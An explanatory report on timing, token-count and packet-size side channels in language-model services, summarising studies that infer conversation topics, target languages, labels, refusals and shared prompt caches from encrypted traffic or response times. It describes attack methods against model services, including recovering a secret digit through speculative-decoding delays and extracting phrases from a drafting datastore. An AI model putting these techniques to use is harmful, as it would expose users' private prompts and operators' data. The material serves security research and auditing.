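# What timing, token counts and compute use reveal about a language model's internal processing

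## How a model answers a request, and what can be measured from outside

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The time it takes to answer a request, the number of tokens it writes and the power its chips draw all depend on what the user asked and what the model did in response. People who cannot read a conversation can often still measure one of these quantities and use it to infer things nobody meant to disclose, such as the topic of an encrypted conversation or whether the model refused a request. Most researchers who study this treat it as a privacy problem, but some have asked whether an inspector could use the same measurements to check what a company is running on its computers.

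### Side channels

A side channel is a measurable by-product of a computation, such as its duration or power draw, that carries information about the data being processed. The idea comes from cryptography. The classic example is from 1996, when Kocher showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* that the time a device takes to use a secret key can be enough to reveal the key.

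The systems in that title raise a number to a secret power. A simple method processes the secret exponent one bit at a time and performs an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. The multiplication time also varies slightly with the message. An observer who knows the messages can therefore guess a bit, calculate how long that step should have taken for each message, and subtract that from the measured totals. The remaining times vary less from message to message if the guess was right, and more if it was wrong. In Kocher's test, with 250 timings per trial, the right guess left less variation than the wrong one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or about 88%.

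Kocher treated this as a problem of detecting a signal in noise, where the signal is the variation in time that the secret causes and the noise is all other variation. Noise alone is a weak defence, because the number of measurements an observer needs grows only as the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 measurements break a system whose timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second raises that number to ten million, which is more than most attackers could collect, but cryptographers don't regard that margin as safe. The obvious alternative is to make every operation take the same time, but this is hard to achieve and slow, because every operation must then take as long as the slowest case. Language model services face much the same trade-off, because many of the techniques that make them fast on average work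 by spending less time on some inputs than on others.

### The path of a request

When a prompt reaches a model service, it may first wait in a queue. The model then processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and writes the reply one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. According to *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on speeding up the writing phase, computing power limits the speed of the first phase, while the second is limited by the need to load all of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory for each new token. Most services batch requests from several users so that they can share each load of the weights. One user's timings therefore depend partly on other users' requests.

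The service usually starts sending a reply before it is complete. Carlini and Nasr (2024) note in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all stream replies token by token so that users can start reading early. Streaming lets an outside observer record a series of times during the reply instead of only the total.

The stream travels over an encrypted connection, normally using the Transport Layer Security (TLS) standard, which also protects ordinary web browsing. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each packet or when it was sent, and Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, states that TLS is open to analysis of both. Such analysis is easiest when there are few possible messages, as with a video server that offers a fixed catalogue, but Rescorla adds that it yields usable information in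 more complicated cases too. The standard has no specific defence against this analysis, though it lets applications pad their messages with filler to disguise their length. Robust defences tend to add both delay and traffic.

Three quantities describe the timing of a reply. The time to first token is the delay between sending the prompt and receiving the first token of the reply, and it includes any time in the queue, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) spells out. The inter-token time is the delay between one token and the next. The output token count is the number of tokens in the reply. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for customers who use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, combines them in a formula:

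total time ≈ time to first token + (output token count × inter-token time)

Take some invented numbers. Suppose a service needs 0.4 seconds to produce the first token and 20 milliseconds for each token of the reply. A 300-token answer then takes 0.4 + 300 × 0.02 = 6.4 seconds, and a 40-token refusal takes 0.4 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.2 seconds. (Strictly, the first token has already arrived by the time the second term starts, so the longer answer has only 299 gaps and takes 6.38 seconds. Nobody measuring over the internet would notice.)

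The second term usually accounts for most of the total time, so duration is a good proxy for the length of the reply. Microsoft's guide says that each prompt token adds much less time than each reply token, and OpenAI's *Latency optimization* gives a rule of thumb that halving the output may roughly halve the wait. In the invented example, cutting the answer from 300 tokens to 150 reduces the total from 6.4 seconds to 3.4.

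The total time is only a proxy, though. A busy server that needs 30 milliseconds per token will finish a 200-token answer in 6.4 seconds as well, so someone who knows only the total time cannot tell the two cases apart. A helpful answer may also be shorter than a refusal, for example if the user asked for the capital of France. An observer must know how fast the service was running at that moment to infer length from time, and must also have some idea of how long the answer would otherwise have been to infer a refusal from length.

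### What changes the timing

In the formula, the time to first token and the inter-token time are fixed for a given service. In practice both vary, and some of the variation depends on the text.

One cause is the prompt cache. Many prompts open with the same material, such as a long set of instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. While processing a prompt, the model computes intermediate results for every token. The service can store these results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, which is called a cache hit. The match has to start at the first token and run unbroken. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two nearly identical sentences that fail to match because one starts with "The" and the other with "A". A hit shortens the time to first token. In measurements reported in *Governing the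 KV Cache* (2026), requests that shared an opening of 2,119 tokens with a cached prompt took 22% of the usual time to first token, and those that shared 1,447 tokens took 37%. The model still has to generate the whole reply, so almost all the time is saved before the first token appears.

Speculative decoding reduces the average time per token. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. The service keeps the draft up to the first disagreement and continues from there. Carlini and Nasr say this can roughly double the speed, but the gain is uneven because the small model drafts predictable text more successfully than surprising text. Some other speed-ups, such as doing the arithmetic at lower precision, make all requests faster alike and so reveal nothing about the text. Carlini and Nasr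 list eight published techniques whose benefit does vary with the text.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router picks a few of the many sub-networks, or experts, to process each token. Which experts it picks depends on the text. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), an earlier study called MoEcho found that other programs on the same hardware can detect the resulting load.

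Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and the user may never see them. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* puts these steps at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request. OpenAI hides the text but counts the tokens and bills them as output. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, which leaves 162 for the answer. Hidden tokens take as long to generate as visible ones. If 250 of the 300 tokens in the invented example were reasoning tokens, the user would wait about 5.4 seconds for the answer to start, and the total time would still be 6.4 seconds.

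Many services run safety filters alongside the model. Microsoft passes both the prompt and the reply through separate classifiers that look for harmful content, and says that this adds delay. When a request is refused, the model may have written the refusal itself, or a filter may have blocked the prompt or the reply, and these may take different amounts of time. It may be impossible to tell which happened from the length of the wait alone.

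When the time or compute needed to process an input depends on its content, an attacker can look for inputs that need unusually large amounts and use them to make a service unusable. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey these slowdown attacks in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* and distinguish them from timing side channels, which leak information without the observer having to make the model do extra work.

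### Three meanings of "internal processing"

A model's "internal processing" can mean at least three things, and a measurement that helps us understand one of them may not help with the others.

"Internal processing" can mean how the serving system saves work, including whether it found a prompt in the cache, how many drafted tokens it could keep, and how it batched requests. These are facts about the software around the model. A cache hit suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening. That may be a serious leak, but the hit would mean the same thing if the operator swapped in a different model.

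Internal processing can mean the model's choices, such as whether to answer or refuse, in what language, and at what length. These choices show up mostly in the output token count. A short reply may indicate a refusal, but not the reason for it. Timing does not distinguish a model that correctly recognised a dangerous request from one that misread a harmless question as dangerous.

Internal processing can also mean the model's reasoning, the route by which it gets from question to answer. The closest measure available to an outsider is the number of reasoning tokens. That number tends to rise with the difficulty of the task, but according to OpenAI's guide it also depends on an effort setting that the customer picks. Two 1,000-token chains of reasoning can have completely different content, and one may be sound while the other is nonsense.

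One observation can have several causes, which are easy to confuse. A quick reply, for example, might come from a cache hit, a lightly loaded server, predictable text or a model that wrote few reasoning tokens. Experiments have to be designed to separate these causes. To test whether the pace of a reply was informative by itself, Carlini and Nasr requested just 150 tokens for every prompt, so that differences in length could not provide information.

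### Who can measure what

What an observer can infer also depends on their access. Apart from the operator, the customer who sends a request can see the most about it, because the reply includes a usage record. According to OpenAI's help pages, this record can include counts of cached and reasoning tokens, depending on the model. However, the record is meant for accounting and does not always match the timing. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching warns that a request billed at the cached rate is not guaranteed to be faster.

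A network observer can see the size and timing of encrypted packets but cannot read them. The observer could be an internet provider, someone who has taken over a router on the path, or anyone on the same wireless network. Researchers took this idea of an observer from work on website fingerprinting, in which an observer tries to recognise which site a person is visiting from the pattern of encrypted traffic. IETF's *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (2020) describes an observer who can link traffic to a particular user and watch it, but cannot add, drop or change anything.

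A co-tenant is another customer whose program runs on the same physical server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) studies a co-tenant that uses a different graphics chip from the victim and shares only the server's memory controller with it. The co-tenant can still measure how long the victim's model keeps generating, at least when the model is set up to move data constantly between its chip and main memory. To convert that duration into a token count, the co-tenant must first calibrate on a process whose output lengths are known.

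The operator runs the hardware and the model, so it can in principle measure everything, but its employees may have access to less. According to *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026), many per-request logs store the input token count alongside the model's name. An employee who is allowed to read the logs but not the conversations therefore also has to rely on by-products, such as token counts.

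A verifier is an outside party that checks that an operator runs only the work it has declared, using whatever measurements an agreement provides for. Unlike the people the other observers mostly watch, the operator knows it is being watched, controls the equipment, and might have a reason to mislead the verifier.

| Party | What it can measure | What it cannot see directly |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Timing and text of its own replies; its own token counts, often including cached and reasoning tokens | Other customers' requests; the text of hidden reasoning |
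| Network observer | Size, timing and direction of encrypted packets | Any text; exact token counts |
| Co-tenant | Load on shared hardware, and how long it lasts | Any text; the victim's account or network traffic |
| Operator | Text, timing, token counts, hardware load and power draw | Little, though individual staff may see only logs |
| Verifier | Power draw or other hardware readings, as agreed with the operator | Usually the text and the model's weights |

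### How researchers score a guess

Nearly all the studies in this field end with a detector, a program that uses measurements to predict whether a reply was a refusal or whether a conversation was about a certain topic. Researchers score detectors in several ways, and the scores are not interchangeable.

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it flags. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 conversations concern a sensitive topic, and that a detector flags 25 conversations, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Its accuracy is 985/1,000, or 98.5%, but that figure is misleading because a program that never flagged anything would score 98%.

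Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracies on the two classes. The detector gets 75% of the sensitive conversations right and 99% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.87. The program that never flags anything gets 0% and 100%, which average to 0.5, the same as guessing.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", applies to detectors that produce a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that the detector scores a random true case above a random false one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1. Because the AUC compares cases in pairs, it does not require a threshold score for flagging a case.

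Precision needs the most care because it depends on how common the true cases are. Many experiments use equal numbers of true and false cases. Carlini and Nasr, for example, define their task as though the user flipped a coin to decide whether to send a message with the property in question. The invented detector above would have a precision of about 99% in a test like that. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision is 60% when one conversation in 50 is sensitive, and about 7% when one in 1,000 is.

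## Controlled experiments on generation speed and reply length

To test what timing reveals, researchers can send a model prompts they choose, record how the replies arrive, and check whether a program can tell the prompts apart using only the recordings. Three papers from 2024 describe such tests, one on the pace of generation, one on the number of tokens that arrive together, and one on the length of the whole reply. All three found leaks, mostly under conditions that favoured the observer.

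### Why some text arrives faster

Carlini and Nasr first sorted speed-ups by whether the saving depends on the text. Those that help every request alike include quantization (using lower-precision arithmetic), distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and FlashAttention, which moves data around the chip more efficiently during one of the model's main calculations. The eight techniques that depend on the text save more time when the next token is easy to predict, as it is after "1 + 2 =" compared with "log(53.5) =". Seven are designed to produce several tokens at once, and the eighth skips some of the model's layers when possible.

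Speculative decoding is the best known of the eight, and Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025) call it the leading approach to faster text generation in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*. Jones, Yuan and Maffeis explain in *Speedbumps* (2026) that each pass of the large model yields the draft tokens it accepts plus one more, because checking the drafts also produces a token. This token replaces the first rejected draft token or, if none was rejected, is added at the end.

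Suppose, purely for illustration, that the small model drafts four tokens per pass and that a pass takes 50 milliseconds, drafting included. A 100-token reply then takes the following times:

| Drafts accepted in each pass | Tokens per pass | Passes needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 5 | 20 | 1.0 s |
| 1 of 4 | 2 | 50 | 2.5 s |
| 0 of 4 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 s |

The two replies have the same length and come from the same model on the same server, but the second takes 1.5 seconds longer. Anyone measuring over the internet would notice that difference. Classical timing attacks often have to detect differences of microseconds, which network noise easily hides. Language models are so much slower that Carlini and Nasr could use ordinary network recordings.

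Real text falls somewhere between the rows of the table. If the large model accepts each draft with probability α, the small model drafts γ tokens per pass, and one run of the small model takes a fraction c of the time of one run of the large model, then Sandler and colleagues give the expected gain over ordinary generation as

speed-up = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / [(1 − α)(1 + γc)]

The part without c is the expected number of tokens per pass. It equals 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ, since a drafted token only counts if the large model has accepted all the drafts before it. With four drafted tokens, an acceptance probability of 0.9 gives about 4.1 tokens per pass, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 1.9. Text with the higher acceptance probability therefore arrives roughly twice as fast. The time spent running the small model doesn't affect this ratio, because it is the same per pass for both texts.

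### Two prompts, then two topics

Carlini and Nasr first ran open models on their own server, using the five techniques for which they could find working public code. A simulated user on another machine sent prompts over an encrypted connection, and an observer recorded only when the packets of the reply arrived. In the easiest test, the user asked for either 50 random numbers or the first 50 numbers in order. The observer could tell which request the user had made with close to 100% success for every technique. Counting produces about the most predictable text possible, so this test mainly showed that the timing differences can still be detected through encryption and over a network.

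In the next test, which was closer to real use, the simulated user asked for either medical advice or help with a coding task, and ChatGPT wrote the user's follow-up messages over eight rounds of conversation. After training on separate conversations, the observer's program identified the topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the technique. Its accuracy rose during the conversation, as one would expect if each reply adds another noisy measurement. Carlini and Nasr warn against using these figures to rank the techniques. Several techniques need specially adapted models, so the model often changed along with the technique.

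The program also chose between only two topics, which were equally common. If one conversation in 50 were medical, and the program were equally accurate on both topics, about 15% of its medical flags would be correct at the lowest of these success rates and about 91% at the highest. Real users also discuss other topics, which could lower either figure.

### Commercial services in 2023 and 2024

An outsider can't see which speed-ups a commercial service uses, so Carlini and Nasr first checked whether OpenAI's GPT-4 was faster on easy text. They timed the first 100 tokens of replies to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and to harder ones, such as writing a program that tests whether a number is prime. The June 2023 release took equally long for both. A later preview of GPT-4 Turbo was about 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the full release of April 2024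 was twice as fast. An acceptance gap like the one in the calculation above would be enough to produce the twofold difference, but Carlini and Nasr could not tell which technique OpenAI had adopted.

The leak grew with the speed gap. Across three GPT-4 releases, each newer one was easier to attack than the last, and within each company's family, larger models leaked more than smaller ones. Carlini and Nasr attribute the trend across GPT-4 releases to more aggressive optimisation, but they had to use release date as a rough stand-in for how optimised a model was.

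GPT-3.5 leaked the least information of the OpenAI models tested, but the program still distinguished the two number prompts with 94.7% accuracy and could label half of the interactions without mistakes. A plot of the delays suggests that a change in rhythm made the prompts distinguishable. Both kinds of reply began with similar timing, but around the 50th token the sequential numbers started to arrive with a pause and then two tokens in quick succession, while the random numbers kept their original pace.

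The attack at first had a much lower success rate, 60%, against Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, because the service sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the times between packets were not the times between tokens. Carlini and Nasr then used a second side channel, the size of each packet, to estimate how many tokens it held. With the timing corrected this way, they could distinguish two prompts with 100% accuracy.

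Results were weaker on the ChatGPT website, where Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes as well as timing. They asked for short stories in ten languages and identified the language in 49% of cases for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-4o, against 10% for guessing. German, Russian and Chinese were much easier to recognise than the other languages. For medical and programming questions, accuracy after one message was 79% and 82%, against 50% for guessing. That test used 40 questions, each asked 20 times. If the program was tested on questions it had also been trained on, it could have scored well by recognising individual questions rather than their topic.

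Some of the recordings also went out of date. When Carlini and Nasr trained their programs on recordings from one day and kept testing them for a month, the attacks on two Claude 3 models stayed effective, while those on GPT-4 Turbo slowly got worse. The attack on GPT-3.5 worked until nearly the end of the month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An observer would therefore have to keep retraining on new recordings from the live service. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the percentages describe the services as they were then.

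### The number of tokens that arrive together

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used the grouping of tokens into packets as their signal, although it was an obstacle for Carlini and Nasr. If a server sends all the tokens from one pass together, a packet is larger when the large model has accepted more drafted tokens. In the invented example, predictable text would arrive in packets of five tokens and less predictable text in packets of two. The sequence of packet sizes therefore shows roughly where in the reply the drafting succeeded.

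Wei and colleagues took 50 medical questions, recorded the packet sizes of many replies to each, then tried to identify which question had prompted a new reply from its packet sizes. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. They tested four kinds of speculative decoding, which differ mainly in where the drafts come from. REST looks them up in a store of existing text, LADE reuses word sequences from the model's own earlier output, BiLD generates them with a separate small model, and EAGLE predicts them from the large model's internal features. They ran the first three on their own machines and EAGLE on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user.

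| Technique | Same questions, low randomness | Same questions, high randomness | Reworded questions, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% | 40% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% | 18.8% |
| EAGLE (remote server) | 77.6% | 24.0% | – |

"Randomness" here means temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. At a low temperature the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the pattern of packet sizes repeats too. Answers vary more at a high temperature, which makes the pattern less useful, except with REST. The success rates above 90% come from research prototypes, mostly at low temperature, with an observer who had already recorded the exact questions.

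Wei and colleagues argue that the pattern reflects the meaning of the exchange as well as its form, because the prototypes leaked just as badly when all 50 questions opened with the same words and differed only in the disease. But a reply about asthma uses different words from a reply about gout, so the program may have recognised replies it had seen before. Rewording the questions, which should preserve the meaning, cut the success rate to 40% at best. In another test, they trained the program on questions about 50 common diseases chosen without reference to the test set, and counted a guess as correct if the disease had similar symptoms to the right one. The program succeeded in 23% to 36% of cases, against 6% for random guessing. So the pattern reveals some information about the subject, but far less than one would infer from the headline figures.

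Wei and colleagues also compared packet sizes with timing. On the remote server with EAGLE, timing alone identified only 14.4% of the questions at low temperature, and 6.4% when they simulated a heavily loaded server. Packet sizes gave 77.6% in both conditions. This doesn't contradict Carlini and Nasr's much higher scores, since choosing among 50 questions is harder than choosing between two prompts, and 14.4% is still seven times the guessing rate. It does suggest that timing alone is a poor way to pick out one question from a long list over a real network. (Wei and colleagues had altered the server to imitate the way ChatGPT sent its tokens, so the comparison is not an exact repeat of the earlier tests.)

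The same signal can expose the operator's data. REST drafts tokens from a store of text, which held 120,000 earlier conversations in this test. When several tokens arrive together, the drafted ones must have come from the store, so a customer who can read the reply and see how its tokens are grouped learns which phrases the store contains. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. This would matter most if the store held private conversations or proprietary documents.

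Later studies combine the two signals. *Whisper Leak* (2025), for instance, describes a program that infers a prompt's topic from the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets. Providers can obscure both by padding packets or sending tokens in batches.

### The length of the reply

The number of tokens in a reply can reveal private information even when the service sends the whole reply at once. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) studied this in translation, where the count depends on the language the user is translating into, and in text classification, where it depends on the label the model assigns.

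The first leak comes from how models divide text into tokens. A model's vocabulary contains more whole words and long fragments for languages that were common in its training text, so the same sentence needs more tokens in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues assumed an observer who knows the source language, the size of the request and reply in bytes, and the number of tokens in the reply. From these, the observer can calculate the reply's average bytes per token and how much longer or shorter the text became in translation. Using either measure alone, the observer could identify the target language about 70% of the time on Tower, a translation model based on Llama 2. Using both raised accuracy to 82.5% on Tower, compared with 77% and 81% on two other translation models.

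The success rates behind those averages varied widely by language. With Tower, the program always recognised translations into Chinese, Russian and Korean, but often confused French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian with one another. The averages are also for an observer who sees 50 requests from the same user, all into the same language. With ten requests the success rate on Tower was 66.3%, and with one it was 48%, compared with about 10% for guessing among Tower's ten languages. The method did not depend on having seen similar sentences, since the rate was still 79.1% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on a different collection of texts.

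For the second task, a model chose between two labels, such as "similar" and "not similar" for a pair of arguments, and then explained its choice. Its explanations tended to be longer for one label than for the other. With a version of Google's Gemma 2, this let the observer infer the label correctly 63% to 67% of the time on average over 12 tasks, where guessing would give 50%. One of the 12 tasks leaked almost nothing, because its two labels produced explanations of similar length. The rates above 70% that Zhang and colleagues emphasise come from prompts containing worked examples that exaggerated the difference, with long explanations for the label that already attracted longer ones. With these prompts, the observer's success rate for GPT-4o averaged 86.9% over five tasks. Such prompts are unfavourable rather than typical, although a company could write one by accident.

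Zhang and colleagues also checked whether reply length revealed the model's chosen label more strongly when that label was correct. The leak was only about one percentage point stronger, and they saw no sign of a link between correctness and the difference in length.

An observer who can't count tokens can try to estimate the count from the total time. On the researchers' own hardware, the correlation between time and token count was at least 0.987, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. In the translation test, with the user in Ohio and the server in Oregon, timing worked about as well as the true count. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.37. Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons, including speculative decoding and interference from other customers' requests. Most of the noise came from the servers, since the time per token on OpenAI's service varied more than twofold while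 network delay varied by about 30%.

They still inferred GPT-4o's label 74.7% of the time, again with the exaggerated examples, by sending their own requests at about the same time to measure the service's speed. But the observer had to know the model's task and have practised on it beforehand. Reply length is also useless when it doesn't differ between the cases of interest. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, for example, duration did not reveal refusals by Mistral-7B, which mostly answered forbidden prompts at full length.

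### What newer work says about pace

Drafting methods have improved since 2024, but they still work better on predictable text. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, compared six recent methods on ten sets of test prompts. They split these into a more predictable half and a less predictable half, according to how uncertain the large model was about each next token. In one set of runs with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the three main families of methods produced 5.4 to 6.4 tokens per pass on the more predictable half and 3.3 to 3.7 on the other. The fastest method generated about 613 tokens a second on the more predictable half and 351 on the other.

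Drafting has also become a standard feature. Zhou and colleagues list Qwen3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning among the models that come with a way to draft tokens. *NetEcho* (2025) notes that DeepSeek had started predicting several tokens at a time in its live service, which may open a similar side channel. The underlying cause of the leaks therefore remains, but these reports don't show how much any particular service leaks today, since that depends on how it groups and sends the tokens.

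The speedup from drafting also depends on how busy the server is. In Zhou and colleagues' test of short drafts, the best method was 2.67 times as fast as ordinary generation with one request at a time, but only about 1.5 times as fast with 64 requests at once. With longer drafts, the gain at 64 requests almost vanished. A busy server still gets more tokens from each pass on predictable text, so the leak remains even when the speedup is small. But an operator has good reason to shorten drafts or stop drafting at busy times, and timings recorded under light load may then be a poor guide to timings under heavy load.

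On live services, timing can also depend on the serving system and the model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that some categories of prompt produced longer gaps between packets than others, even with the same model. This is consistent with mathematical and algorithmic prompts taking a different amount of effort, but the recordings could not separate the time spent generating tokens from delays in serving and packing them. Response time also varies between models, and *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) uses it to help estimate how many layers and parameters a hidden model has. An observer who doesn't know which model is running could therefore mistake a property of the model for a property of the text.

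The speed of speculative decoding depends on how often the small and large models agree, so a slow passage is not necessarily one that the large model found difficult. Sandler and colleagues prove that when the large model predicts the text of a task well, the acceptance rate is close to a measure of how well the small model predicts it. They also had two Qwen2.5 models solve the same kind of school mathematics problems in several languages, and found a 13% gap in acceptance between the fastest and slowest languages. Japanese was the slowest and had the least accurate answers. A Japanese speaker may thus wait longer for an answer to an equally easy question because the small model is worse at Japanese.

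Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, found that acceptance correlated only weakly with the large model's uncertainty about the next token (−0.15 to −0.20). Of the four kinds of text he tested, casual chat had the highest uncertainty and the highest acceptance rate, 56.5%, compared with 51.8% for algebra. His explanation is that a chatbot has many acceptable ways to continue a conversation, but both models tend to produce the same stock phrases, whereas in algebra there may be only one right number, and the small model often gets it wrong.

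Abdellatif tested a single pair of fairly old models on 200 prompts, and the differences between kinds of text were small. Zhou and colleagues' drafting methods, which were trained on the large model's own replies, were slower on a standard set of chat prompts than on school mathematics, the reverse of Abdellatif's ordering. An observer who had learned from Abdellatif's system that fast text means small talk would therefore guess wrongly on Zhou's.

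Timing can reveal the large model's answer in the special case where the observer already knows what the small model will draft. Carlini and Nasr showed this with open models and an attacker who could add a question to a user's prompt but could not read the reply. The prompt contained a secret number, and the attacker added a question about whether it began with a certain digit. The small model always drafted "no", while the large model nearly always answered correctly, so the delay after a rejected draft meant "yes". The delay revealed the answer about 97% of the time. The attacker learned one digit of the number but did not learn how the large model had worked out its answer.

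## Statistical audits of commercial services for cached prompts

A prompt cache can leak information about a user's prompt, whereas the experiments on pace and length concerned the reply. An attacker doesn't need to see the victim's traffic. An ordinary account with the same service may be enough if the service shares a cache between customers. In 2024 some companies had not said whether they did this. Gu and colleagues designed a statistical test that uses response times to detect cache sharing, and applied it to 17 providers in September and early October of that year.

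### What a fast reply gives away

A prompt cache works because, in chat models, the intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are the same for any two prompts that share an opening. A hit saves roughly

time saved ≈ matching tokens × processing time per prompt token

At an invented 0.1 milliseconds per token, a match of 5,000 tokens brings the start of the reply forward by half a second.

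When customers share a cache, a fast reply to text that a customer has never sent suggests that someone else has sent it. Gu and colleagues distinguish three levels of sharing. With per-user caching, a prompt can match only earlier prompts from the same person, so a fast reply reveals nothing about other people's prompts. With per-organisation caching, it can match prompts from anyone on the same company account, so an employee could in principle learn about the chief executive's prompts, although the company decides who belongs to the account. With global caching, it can match a prompt from any customer.

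The observer has to supply the text, so the simplest use of a shared cache is to confirm a guess. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a law firm that processes documents with a language model. An opponent who already has one of the documents could find out that the firm is working on the case.

### Two sets of 250 timings

Gu and colleagues acted as both customers. They sent a long prompt of random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same opening and a different ending from another, and measured how long the first token of the second reply took to arrive. The second prompt could be a cache hit. For comparison, they timed new random prompts, which could only be misses, since the chance that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens is below 10⁻²⁵. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order.

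The null hypothesis is that both sets come from one distribution, as they would if the service kept nothing from the first account that could speed up the second. To test it, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For any time t, one can work out what share of the possible hits arrived within t and subtract the share of the misses that did. The statistic is the largest value of this difference:

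D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Here F_hit(t) and F_miss(t) are the shares of possible hits and of misses that have arrived by time t. If 60% of the possible hits but only 20% of the misses had arrived by 0.3 seconds, the gap would be 40 percentage points. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, which is useful because a few replies may be very slow for reasons unrelated to caching.

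The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Many fields accept a p-value of 0.05 as evidence of an effect, but Gu and colleagues required 10⁻⁸, and an even lower value when they ran several tests of the same question. With 250 timings in each set, a p-value of 10⁻⁸ requires a gap of about 27 percentage points. The researchers ran 44 audits, counting each combination of model and sharing level as one, and the chance of any false alarm among them was below one in two million.

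"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at 8 of the 17 providers tested and global sharing at 7: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The table gives some of the results for global sharing, along with the gaps that the published p-values imply.

| Model | Smallest p-value | Gap (percentage points) | Global sharing detected |
|---|---|---|---|
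| Llama 3 8B at Replicate | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 100 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B at Perplexity | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | 77 | Yes |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 41 | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 0.20 | 8 | No |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 0.24 | 8 | No |

A gap of 100 points means that all 250 possible hits at Replicate were faster than all 250 misses. OpenAI is on the list of seven only because of its embedding model. Its chat model, GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation. Both companies had documented this policy, so the two models served as a check on the method.

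The tiny p-values rule out chance, but not every other explanation. If a service answered faster whenever another request had just arrived, the possible hits would be faster even without a cache. The results for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku count against this explanation, at least for those two services, because the researchers used the same procedure and found no difference between organisations.

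A negative result is much weaker evidence. A service that shared its cache on one request in ten would produce a gap of about 10 points, far too small to reach the threshold. For the embedding models of OpenAI and Azure, Gu and colleagues detected sharing only after sending each prompt many times from the first account, perhaps because these services spread requests across several servers with separate caches. At DeepSeek they detected no timing difference (p = 0.75), although the company's usage records showed that their requests were hitting the cache. Those records also indicated that DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user, as it had stated.

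Song and colleagues had seen a timing difference at DeepSeek a few weeks earlier, on 29 August 2024. They got faster replies to repeated identical requests at 7 of 11 services, but this did not test whether customers shared a cache. They report that the timing difference at OpenAI had become unstable by late December, although usage records still showed a working cache. The timing difference can evidently fade while a company still caches prompts.

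The audit therefore establishes a company's policy on sharing cached prompts, with a known limit on false alarms, but it can't show that anyone has obtained a real user's prompt. The prompts were random letters and the researchers owned both accounts, so nobody's privacy was at stake. Timings measured from outside also can't show whether someone else had already exploited the sharing. Checking the policy this way is cheap, since even the larger tests of chat models cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each.

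### An accidental disclosure about OpenAI's embedding model

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that software such as a search engine can compare texts by meaning. Most embedding models, like chat models, are transformers, a family of neural networks with two main designs. In an encoder, every token can draw on every other, so changing the end of a text alters the intermediate results for its beginning. In a decoder, each token draws only on earlier ones. A service can therefore reuse results for an opening that two texts share only if the model is a decoder.

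Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small processed a text faster when it had the same opening as an earlier text but a different ending. The embedding changed with the ending, so the service was not returning a stored answer. If the model is a transformer, it must be a decoder, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A customer could infer this using only their own prompts, without a cache shared between customers.

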